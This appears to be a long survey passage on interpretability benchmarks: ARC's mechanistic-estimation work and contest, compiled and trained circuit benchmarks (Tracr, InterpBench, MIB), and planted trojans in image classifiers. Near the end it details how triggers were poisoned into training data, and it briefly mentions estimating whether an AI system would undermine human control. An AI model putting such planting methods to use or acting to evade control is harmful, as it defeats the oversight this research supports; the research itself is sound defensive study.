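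ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. The signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them account for 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four safe wedges accounts for 4, and the near-equality in each of the other two wedges accounts for 11. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is essentially exact. ARC considers the network fully understood because 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation behind it. ARC argues that training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but the match is a judgement because ARC did not measure how much optimisation the training supplied.

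### Why 432 parameters are too many

ARC checked the six wedges one at a time. That approach fails for deeper networks, and a recurrent network gets deeper with every number in its input. At each step a neuron can be on or off, which can split the existing regions into smaller ones, so the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. A region-by-region explanation would soon contain more bits of surprise than the weights contain information. At 32 bits per weight, 432 weights hold fewer than 14,000 bits, and the optimisation that produced them cannot amount to more bits than that. Checking every region would also take far longer than sampling.

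The network with d = 4 and n = 3 has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. It is already too deep for ARC to accept a region-by-region account, but its weights have approximate symmetries that let ARC treat many regions together. ARC made two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and both were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis was good enough for ARC to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

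With d = 16 and n = 10, the network has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC looked for features in its hidden state and found some clean ones. The values of neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 to the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. If the network reads 3, 5 and 4, neuron 2 goes through 0, 3 and 5 while neuron 4 goes through 3, 2 and 0.

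Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the newest number. Neurons 1 and 6 hold similar differences, but each leaves one recent position out of the maximum. Leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position held the largest number, so these neurons carry information about where the largest number was. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

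This accounts for 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that are harder to separate, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built version. The descriptions are all approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore has a partial explanation of the network, but no good estimate of how often it is right. Five neurons with clear roles might count as a success in an ordinary interpretability paper.

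ARC challenged other researchers to match random sampling at estimating this network's accuracy, using the same amount of computation. Because the accuracy is already public, a solver could just return 95.3%. To prevent this, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, and averaging a method's squared error over many noisy copies.

Two readers made serious attempts in the discussion of ARC's post. One found that the activations of four neurons can be predicted well from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The other set all inputs to zero except the largest two, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. According to this reader, the hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and the output weights convert its angle into a position.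 Switching off almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

A commenter asked for a mechanistic estimate based on this description, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. The second reader replied that once a large number has arrived, the set of active neurons at each later step is quite stable. With that set fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear and standard methods apply. But neither reader produced an accuracy figure to compare with sampling, so these attempts did not meet the challenge.

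### Estimates for random networks

ARC describes its analysis of AlgZoo as a warm-up. It ultimately wants an algorithm that makes mechanistic estimates automatically, and it started with networks that nobody has trained. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network that consists only of ordinary layers of neurons. ARC's version has no biases, which are constants that many networks add to each neuron's sum, and computes

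M(x) = W_(L+1)·ReLU(W_L · … ReLU(W_1·x) … ),

with random numbers for weights. The quantity to estimate is E[M(X)], the average output when every entry of the input X comes independently from a standard normal distribution.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that never runs the network. In the first layer, a neuron's sum is exactly normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the length ‖w‖ of its weight vector. Its average output after the ReLU is therefore exactly ‖w‖/√(2π), or about 0.4‖w‖. From the second layer on, the sums are only approximately normal, because they add up ReLU outputs. The algorithm describes their distributions by cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and variance and then measures departures from the normal shape. It calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, a procedure called cumulant propagation.

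For a fixed depth, sampling to within an error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the width (the number of neurons per layer). ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it must be faster if the network is wide enough. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, it beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same error.

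The algorithm did even better on rare events. Sampling with N inputs reveals almost nothing about events with a probability well below 1/N. With similar computation, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how likely a capable AI system is to undermine human control in unusual situations, even if the system behaves well on every input that testers think to try. But the algorithm gets worse as networks get deeper, so ARC made that weakness the subject of a contest.

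### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC launched the contest in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and returns the average activation of every neuron. Only the last layer counts towards the score. The program can use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged entrants to use language models. Phase 1 had 311 entrants, according to jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd.

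AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the sizes, the budgets in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and the prizes:

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Weights | FLOPs per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 0.5 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
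| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | 2.1 million | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, from 18 August | 1,024 | 16 | 16.8 million | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

One run of the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, so the budget in every round is enough for about 65,000 runs. The organisers calculated the reference answers by sampling with roughly 15,000 times as much computation. An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget it used, and lower scores are better. AIcrowd sets a minimum for that fraction so that an inaccurate program cannot win by using very little computation.

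A software library counts the operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. In Phase 1, entrants could also run code outside the library at an unfavourable rate based on elapsed time. Most of the prize money goes to the best scores, but each phase also has a prize for the best algorithmic idea, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC favours mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code. The separate prize lets ARC reward an idea that advances its research even if a sampling program scores better.

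### Sampling in the lead

ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. In the warm-up round, which used networks with eight layers, the leading entries mostly built on ARC's own cumulant method, often adding small trained networks to correct the result. The networks in Phase 1 were four times as deep, and AIcrowd reported that the best methods there tended to be variations on sampling.

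An entrant's survey of the published write-ups, *A technique census of Phase 1*, gives scores for the main approaches on the public test networks:

| Approach | Score (× 10⁻⁷, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Propagating means and covariances by formula | about 9 at best |
| Plain random sampling | about 6.5 |
| Evenly spread input directions | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Evenly spread directions with further savings or corrections | 0.9 to 1.2 |

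Few of the better entrants published anything. One write-up reports that 864 of the 1,405 submissions scored better than its own, and nearly all of those were undocumented. The survey alone is therefore weak evidence about the best methods, but the organisers, who received every entrant's code, reached the same conclusion.

Depth was the main problem for the formulas. Each layer in these networks passes on errors in the means at nearly their original size, so small errors accumulate over 32 layers. One entrant found that the gain from ARC's third-order cumulant method fell from 46-fold at four layers to an unstable 1.3-fold at 32. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes an improved mechanistic entry that scored about 16.5 × 10⁻⁷, which the team conceded was not a great result. The team also submitted a program based on evenly spread directions, which scored 0.9 × 10⁻⁷.

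Another entrant, jamesrahenry, measured how much the formulas would improve if true values replaced their approximations. With the true means and covariances at every layer, the score would be about 0.55 × 10⁻⁷. Adding each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants would bring it to about 0.08 × 10⁻⁷. He or she concluded that no formula method could win Phase 1, but based this on a comparison with top scores that the organisers later removed. The best remaining score was 0.18 × 10⁻⁷, so a program with the true third and fourth cumulants as well would have ranked first. The experiment shows that the formulas available in Phase 1 were too inaccurate, but better ones might still be able to win.

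### Spreading directions over a sphere

Plain sampling draws random inputs, runs the network on each and averages the results. Its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. Random inputs bunch together in some places and leave gaps in others, so an entrant can do better by choosing them carefully.

One of the leading methods begins with a property of ReLU networks without biases. Doubling the input doubles every sum and every activation, so M(cx) = c·M(x) for any positive number c. A normally distributed input X has a length R and a direction U that are independent of each other. Hence

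E[M(X)] = E[R]·E[M(U)].

The average length E[R] has an exact formula and is about 15.98 for 256 inputs. That leaves only the average over directions, which a program can estimate with a fixed set of points spread evenly over a sphere.

In the plane, one such set has eight points, given by the two axes and the two diagonals, each taken in both directions. The axes are perpendicular to each other, as are the diagonals, and each axis meets each diagonal at 45 degrees. A structure called a Kerdock design extends this pattern to 256 dimensions. It provides 128 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular lines, and the coordinate axes make one more set. Lines from different sets always meet at about 86 degrees. Taking each line in both directions gives 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 points.

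At least four teams built the full set independently. Running the network on all 66,048 points would slightly exceed the budget, but the points are structured enough that a fast transform can replace most of the first layer's computation. The teams saved more computation by skipping neurons that were almost always off. One entry used less than half the budget.

The same entrant proved that this set of points is nearly the best of its kind. In an idealised, infinitely wide network with 32 layers, no other fixed set of at most 66,048 points with non-negative weights could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.023%. Another entrant showed that the method works because the angles between the sets are equal. To do much better, a program would have to adapt its points or their weights to the particular network. In one test, weights chosen with knowledge of the true answer removed about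 96% of the error. The same entrant removed about 1% when using only information a program could legitimately have.

These programs use the weights, for example to find neurons they can skip, but they still run the network tens of thousands of times. They mostly exploit properties that every network in the contest shares, so we learn little about what any particular network computes from a good score.

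### Suspicious scores and provisional results

For a while, two entries led the public table with scores of about 0.001 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.015 × 10⁻⁷, far better than any published method could explain. Several entrants analysed the gap and ruled out the known legitimate techniques. The organisers removed both entries in a final recalculation of the public table, which left almost every other score unchanged. The survey's author says the two scores have not been explained. The new leader's method was also unpublished, and its error was about five times lower than should be possible with a fixed, evenly spread set of points.

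An entrant could score well by learning about the test networks or the operation counter instead of finding a better algorithm. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones. AIcrowd replied that each submission runs on 50 public and 50 private networks, partly to detect such differences. The public networks also seem to have been unusually easy. Only 0.19% of 20,000 random resamples from a larger collection of networks were as easy or easier.

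The operation counter also had faults. For one kind of matrix operation, it counted the multiplications but not the additions, which nearly doubled the budget of anyone who used that operation. An entrant who had exploited the fault in a high-scoring submission reported it and disqualified that score. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the counting library and promised to fix reported faults and re-score affected entries before the final evaluation.

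The official ranking depends on new networks that no entrant has seen. AIcrowd let each team choose up to two submissions for this test after Phase 1 closed on 10 August (*Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date*, 2026). The re-evaluation was still in progress when AIcrowd announced Phase 2, so the Phase 1 scores given here are provisional. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, and one entrant says the winners will be announced on 15 November.

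The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. jamesrahenry's measurements suggest that this should help. He compared a basic formula method with plain sampling, using the same amount of computation for each, and found them about equal at the Phase 1 size. At a width of 1,024, the formula stayed ahead to a depth of about 48 layers, three times the depth of the Phase 2 networks. However, plain sampling is a much weaker baseline than sampling with evenly spread directions. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC still expected cumulant methods to beat carefully spread sampling in the long run, and planned to build a strong version of that sampling to test this. A win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would support that expectation for wide networks of moderate depth, but would not show that the methods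 had overcome the weakness exposed in Phase 1.

### From random to trained networks

Predicting what an untrained network does has little use in itself. ARC describes its work on these random networks as a bet that good methods for them will lead to good methods for trained ones. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step would update the estimate after each small adjustment in training.

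The current algorithm cannot take that step because it assumes that activations are nearly normally distributed and tracks only the simplest departures from this. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important. ARC imagines giving the algorithm advice that identifies which departures to track and changes along with the weights. One version of the idea would treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but ARC doubts that this works as stated.

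The argument for the bet is that trained networks still contain much of the disorder of random ones. In discussing the contest, the organisers complained that interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour and then reach a tangle that nobody can analyse. A researcher who could analyse pure disorder would know whether the tangle mattered. ARC ran into this problem in its own work on the 432-parameter network, where it found five clear neurons, a tangle of denser ones and errors it could not explain.

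One commenter objected that the errors in a trained network probably have structure of their own, so a theory of random errors might not describe them. Another asked what evidence supports the bet. The organisers cited philosophical arguments, examples in which the matching sampling principle seems to hold, and the lack of convincing counterexamples, and called their research plan a judgement call. This is weak support for the inductive step. The base case is also unfinished, since ARC has no method that matches sampling when depth grows in proportion to width.

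Several entrants said they would rather work on trained networks. The organisers worried that contestants would then train a program on many examples to guess the answer from the weights, and that mechanistic methods would struggle to compete with it. AlgZoo already offers a small test of whether methods for random networks carry over to trained ones. It includes five more trained networks with the same design as the 432-parameter one, and a method that carries over should estimate their accuracy at least as well as sampling does.

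### Good estimates without understanding

Even a perfect estimate might not help a person understand the network. Jane Street's hand-built network, for example, outputs 1 only if 16 bytes of an MD5 hash match a stored target. ARC would not expect any explanation of a cryptographic hash function to do better than treating its output as random. On that assumption, the chance that a random text produces a 1 is 1 in 256¹⁶, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. This is a sensible estimate of how often the network outputs a 1, but it doesn't help anyone find the two words that solve the puzzle.

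The entries in ARC's contest show that a program can also make better estimates for reasons its author does not know. Multiplying one formula's result by about 0.992 cuts its squared error to roughly a third. Entrants independently found nearly the same constant, and nobody has derived it. Another entrant trained a network on half a million random networks to propagate means and covariances. Removing the central component of the design, which used 61% of the computation, changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure.

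ARC largely accepts the objection. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'", and wants algorithms that use a model's weights to answer specific questions about it. For predicting how often a model will take a particular dangerous action, a reliable estimate could be more useful than a readable account of a few circuits. But someone has to define that action precisely before an algorithm can estimate its probability. An investigator who does not yet know what is wrong with a model would first need another way to find out.

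## Benchmarks with known circuits

Organisers can check an estimate against a measured accuracy, but to check a description of a network's mechanism, they need a network whose circuit they already know. The surest way to get one is to build it. Jane Street's designer did this by hand for a single puzzle. Researchers at Google DeepMind had automated the process two years earlier.

### Compiling a program into weights

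*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes each token's value separately, as an MLP layer does. A select operation chooses which positions each position attends to, and an aggregate operation averages the values there. Together, they act as an attention head.

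One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

- **is_x = (tokens == "x")** gives 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere.
- **prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)** selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- **frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)** averages the ones and zeros at the selected positions.

For the input x a c x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the last gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler turns the program into a network in six steps:

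1. It draws the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each operation could produce. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are fixed.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed neuron blocks and attention heads.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
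5. It stacks the parts and gives every variable its own perpendicular directions in the lists of numbers that pass between layers.
6. It writes the result as the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

The finished network represents each token with 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. An organiser therefore knows what every number means at every stage, and so has a far more complete answer key than Casper had for his transformer.

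The method works for tasks such as sorting a list or checking that brackets balance. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way. RASP also can't express circuits that only make some next tokens more or less likely, and such circuits are common in language models.

The Tracr paper tried to make its compiled networks more realistic by compressing each token's list of numbers into a shorter one. It trained a single compression matrix, kept all the other weights fixed, and penalised any difference from the original network's output or from its activations after each layer. The counting network needed only 6 numbers per token instead of 14. It dropped the letters that don't affect the answer and stored positions in overlapping directions, much as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

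A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original's, even though training had penalised differences between them. The original network had a separate direction for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one apparently recorded the place as a single number. The source program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked.

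### Training a network around a circuit

Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and its features do not share neurons. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) considered such networks too unrealistic for developing circuit-finding methods, so they trained ordinary transformers and forced each one to use a circuit they had chosen in advance.

The collection contains 86 of these transformers. The circuits in 85 of them come from compiled RASP programs, and the last has a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in the field. In this task, a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". One part of the circuit finds where a repeated name first occurred, another passes that name on, and a third raises the scores of all the other names.

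The researchers first assign each part of the circuit to a part of the new transformer. They then run both on one input, but give one part of the circuit and the matching part of the transformer the values they would have on a second input. They train the transformer to produce the same output as the circuit after this swap, a method called interchange intervention training.

This procedure alone can leave parts outside the circuit affecting the answer. Suppose one part of a network should compute 3x + 2, and two parts outside the circuit add x and subtract x. The two terms cancel, so the network passes every test on the assigned part, but changing either of the other parts would alter the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations outside the circuit and penalise the transformer if its answer changes. They trained their 16 main models until each passed every swap of both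 kinds on separate validation data.

When the researchers later replaced activations with averages, only the parts inside the circuit affected the answer, but some parts outside it also mattered when they set activations to zero. They accept that the built-in circuits may not describe the networks entirely accurately, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had the same trouble with zeroing in Casper's image classifier.

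The trained benchmark models resemble normally trained transformers more closely than compiled models do. In one comparison of three transformers for the same task, the benchmark model's weight distribution was very similar to that of the normally trained transformer. ACDC, an automatic circuit finder that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, also behaved more similarly on these two models. But the benchmark models are still tiny. The one for indirect object identification has six layers with four attention heads each and represents each token with 64 numbers.

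With a known circuit, researchers can check directly whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly beat an older method called subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand found no significant difference between the two methods.

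### Scoring circuits without a key

Nobody knows the full circuits of a language model with billions of parameters. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores a proposed circuit by how well it preserves the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. This requires only a task, a model that can do it, and pairs of contrasting inputs.

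MIB has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Both use four tasks:

- indirect object identification
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the question
- multiple-choice school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, in an easy and a hard set

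The models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The largest is about the size of the model the AIMO organisers tested their first baselines on. Smaller models can't do all the tasks. GPT-2 Small gets 92% on indirect object identification but only 6% on the colour questions.

To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues run the model on one input but replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting input. For the sentence about Mary and John, the contrasting input might have Mary giving the apple, so that the right answer is John. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still say Mary. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

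f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the contrasting answer. N is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced.

Suppose the whole model scores Mary 4 points above John, and scores John 4 points above Mary when every part is replaced. If a circuit scores Mary 2 points above John, its faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that make the wrong answer more likely.

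Larger circuits usually find it easier to preserve behaviour, so MIB scores a method on circuits of many sizes. One measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The other, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between that curve and 1. An invented method with four circuit sizes shows the difference:

| Share of connections kept | m(C) | Faithfulness f | Distance from 1 |
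|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

We can approximate each area by multiplying the average of every two neighbouring values by the gap between their sizes and adding up the results. This gives a CPR of 0.0375 + 0.4 + 0.5625 = 1 and a CMD of 0.0625 + 0.1 + 0.0625 = 0.225. A method with perfect faithfulness at every size would also have a CPR of 1, but a CMD of 0. CPR suits a researcher who wants to find the parts that help a model do a task, because higher is always better, while CMD suits one who wants to explain everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

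### Which circuit finders did best

The most direct way to find a circuit is to replace the activation on one connection with its value from a second input, run the model, and measure the effect. This takes at least one run for every connection, which is impractical for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects in a few runs by using gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. Because a single gradient can be misleading, a variant with integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs.

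MIB also includes a small model with a built-in circuit for indirect object identification, made in the same way as those in InterpBench. The table gives AUROC for that model, where higher is better, and CMD for the others, where lower is better:

| Method | Built-in circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 Small, names (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, names (CMD) | Llama-3.1, names (CMD) | Llama-3.1, hard science (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
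| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients on the inputs had the best average score across tasks on both CMD and CPR. Methods that choose whole attention heads or neuron blocks did badly because each head or block brings all its outgoing connections into the circuit.

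These results suggest that the best methods do not get worse simply because the model is larger. They score as well on indirect object identification in Llama as in GPT-2 Small, which has about a seventieth of the parameters. All the methods score worse on the harder science questions in Llama, so the kind of task seems to matter more than model size within this range.

### Finding a named variable

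The second track starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does the same, some of its activations should encode whether to carry. Solvers submit where in the network they think this happens and a way to isolate the relevant features.

To test the submission, Mueller and colleagues run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the values of those features with their values from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the features record the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

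This track also draws on *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity. For example, a method has to change the continent that a model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city. *RAVEL* used Llama2-7B for its baselines, so interpretability methods had already been tested on language models of this size before MIB.

The simplest method in MIB swaps the entire list of activations, which changes every attribute at once. Another learns which raw dimensions of the list to swap, and a third learns which SAE features to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns new directions in activation space that make the hypothesis fit as well as possible. These are the average scores over layers for Llama-3.1, in per cent:

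| Variable | DAS | Raw dimensions | SAE features | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right answer, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Whether to carry a one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |

DAS did best overall, as expected, since it was the only method that used the hypothesis to build its features. More surprisingly, SAE features scored lower than raw dimensions, averaged over layers, on every variable for which MIB tested both. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available SAEs and gave the two methods the same help in choosing what to swap. The result is evidence against using SAEs to isolate an already named variable, but researchers also use them to look for features nobody has thought of, which MIB does not test.

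### The BlackboxNLP shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, turned MIB into a competition in 2025. Teams uploaded their circuits or features, and the organisers scored them on private test data. For indirect object identification, the private data included names and objects that were not in the public data.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams in the circuit track and two methods from one team in the other track. The team with the best CPR scores averaged the results of four circuit-finding methods. Three were versions of attribution patching. The fourth started from the scores of one of those three and gradually learned which connections to remove.

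Another team improved how it chose connections after scoring them. It resampled the training examples and discarded connections that sometimes seemed to help and sometimes to hurt. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with a positive effect, and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with integer programming, the technique Alex tried on Jane Street's network. This team did especially well on CMD. A third team scored entire paths from input to output instead of single connections, which worked well for GPT-2 Small but poorly for Qwen.

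The organisers describe the gains as notable, but the margins over the baselines were uneven:

| Task and model | Best baseline CPR | Best entry's CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Names, Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Names, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Colour questions, Gemma-2 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
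| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

On CMD, no entry beat the best baseline by more than 0.01, partly because several baselines were already close to zero. The averaging team entered circuits only for the two smallest models, so its success is weak evidence about larger ones. Arad and colleagues suggest that limited memory, computing time or access to processors may explain the gaps. They did not compare how much computation the methods needed.

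Gains were larger in the variable track. Both entries extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. On Llama-3.1, the simpler one raised the average score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, and for its country from 58% to 70%. On carrying, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for plain DAS.

Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible non-linear methods can find almost any variable, even one that the model does not use. Probes have a similar problem, as the experiments on random networks showed. The more flexible entry did about as well as the simpler one, so the extra flexibility was probably not the main source of the gains. But the organisers still want further checks that the variables come from the model and not from the method used to find them.

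### Are built-in circuits too tidy?

Results on built-in circuits may not carry over to language models. Each InterpBench model does one task with one circuit, whereas a language model uses the same weights for many tasks. The InterpBench models also have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test SAEs. A tool could do well on these models by relying on a simple structure that larger models lack.

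The developers of these benchmarks largely agree. Lindner and colleagues call a test on compiled models a "minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method can't find the circuit in their small models, it won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models either. On this view, tests on models with built-in circuits can only rule out bad methods.

That defence assumes that a built-in circuit is easier to find in every respect, which may be false. Lindner and colleagues note that a method might rely on something that real models have and compiled ones lack. InterpBench is a likely example, because basic attribution patching did badly there. The researchers found that the benchmark's models had unusually small gradients, possibly because the models were trained until they passed every swap. The same method did well on several language models in MIB, so its poor results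 on InterpBench may have come from the way those models were made.

MIB's own results show a larger reversal. Replacing one connection at a time gave the best CMD for GPT-2 Small, but on the built-in circuit it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons the method sometimes does badly. They ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, and measuring connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. CMD may also sometimes give a better score to the wrong circuit. Researchers can't check this on GPT-2 Small because they have no complete circuit to compare with.

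Later work gives some reason to doubt faithfulness scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same method found for the same task. Across 14 tasks and four methods, it reports cases where the more faithful circuit reproduced the behaviour less well on new data. The reference circuits can also be poor, as on one task where the reference scored only 34% and several automatic methods found better circuits.

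The circuits are also unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. It cites earlier work in which rewording the prompts markedly changed the circuits found with integrated gradients, the approach that did best in MIB. A high score on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a solver has found the mechanism behind a general ability.

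### Tasks chosen in advance

MIB is useful for comparing methods because it tests them all on the same tasks, models and contrasting inputs. Mueller and colleagues included two heavily studied tasks and two that had received little attention, to guard against the kind of overfitting that Casper warned about. But the organisers always choose the behaviour to explain, and in the variable track they also supply the hypothesis.

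The low scores on carrying are hard to interpret because Llama-3.1 was not built around a known circuit. They could mean that the methods failed to find the carry variable, or that the models add numbers without one. Mueller and colleagues mention both possibilities and a third, that the models store the carry in a non-linear form.

Another obstacle is that many circuit finders need pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour under study, and such pairs are hard to make from ordinary data. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, this has kept most of the work on a small set of standard tasks. Someone who suspects that a model has a hidden flaw, but doesn't know what it is, has no obvious pair of prompts to start from. Organisers can use planted behaviours to test whether solvers can manage without one.

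## Finding behaviours hidden in language models

Organisers can plant a behaviour without knowing how the model will carry it out, and doing so takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. This has let them use the design on larger and larger models. They began with image classifiers, and in 2026 Jane Street used language models with 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as the largest model in MIB.

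### Trojans in image classifiers

Casper's toy puzzles were not his only test of interpretability tools in 2023. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong answer, and a person could recognise any of the triggers:

- A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the photograph. With a smiley emoji anywhere in the image, the network answers "bullfrog".
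- A style trojan responds to the look of the whole image. A photograph redrawn in the texture of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
- A natural-feature trojan responds to an ordinary object. If the photograph contains a fork, the network may answer "cicada".

The researchers altered a small part of the training data and trained the network for two more passes over it. For each patch trojan, they pasted the patch into 1 in 3,000 images and changed those images' labels. For each natural-feature trojan, they relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images that already contained the object. Afterwards, the patches fooled the network at least 92% of the time, and the objects did so 31% to 43% of the time.

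The benchmark compares nine tools that use the network to produce images resembling a trigger. For each tool, 100 people used the images to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. With the best single tool, they were right 49% of the time. No tool helped people recognise the style triggers. The benchmark also covers 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that led to the network's answer. Even on images that already contained a trigger, most of these tools did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

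The same network had four more trojans, which the researchers kept secret for a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports guesses from five entries. All five correctly identified a spoon as the trigger that makes the network output "lawn mower". Two also identified the other three triggers: a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

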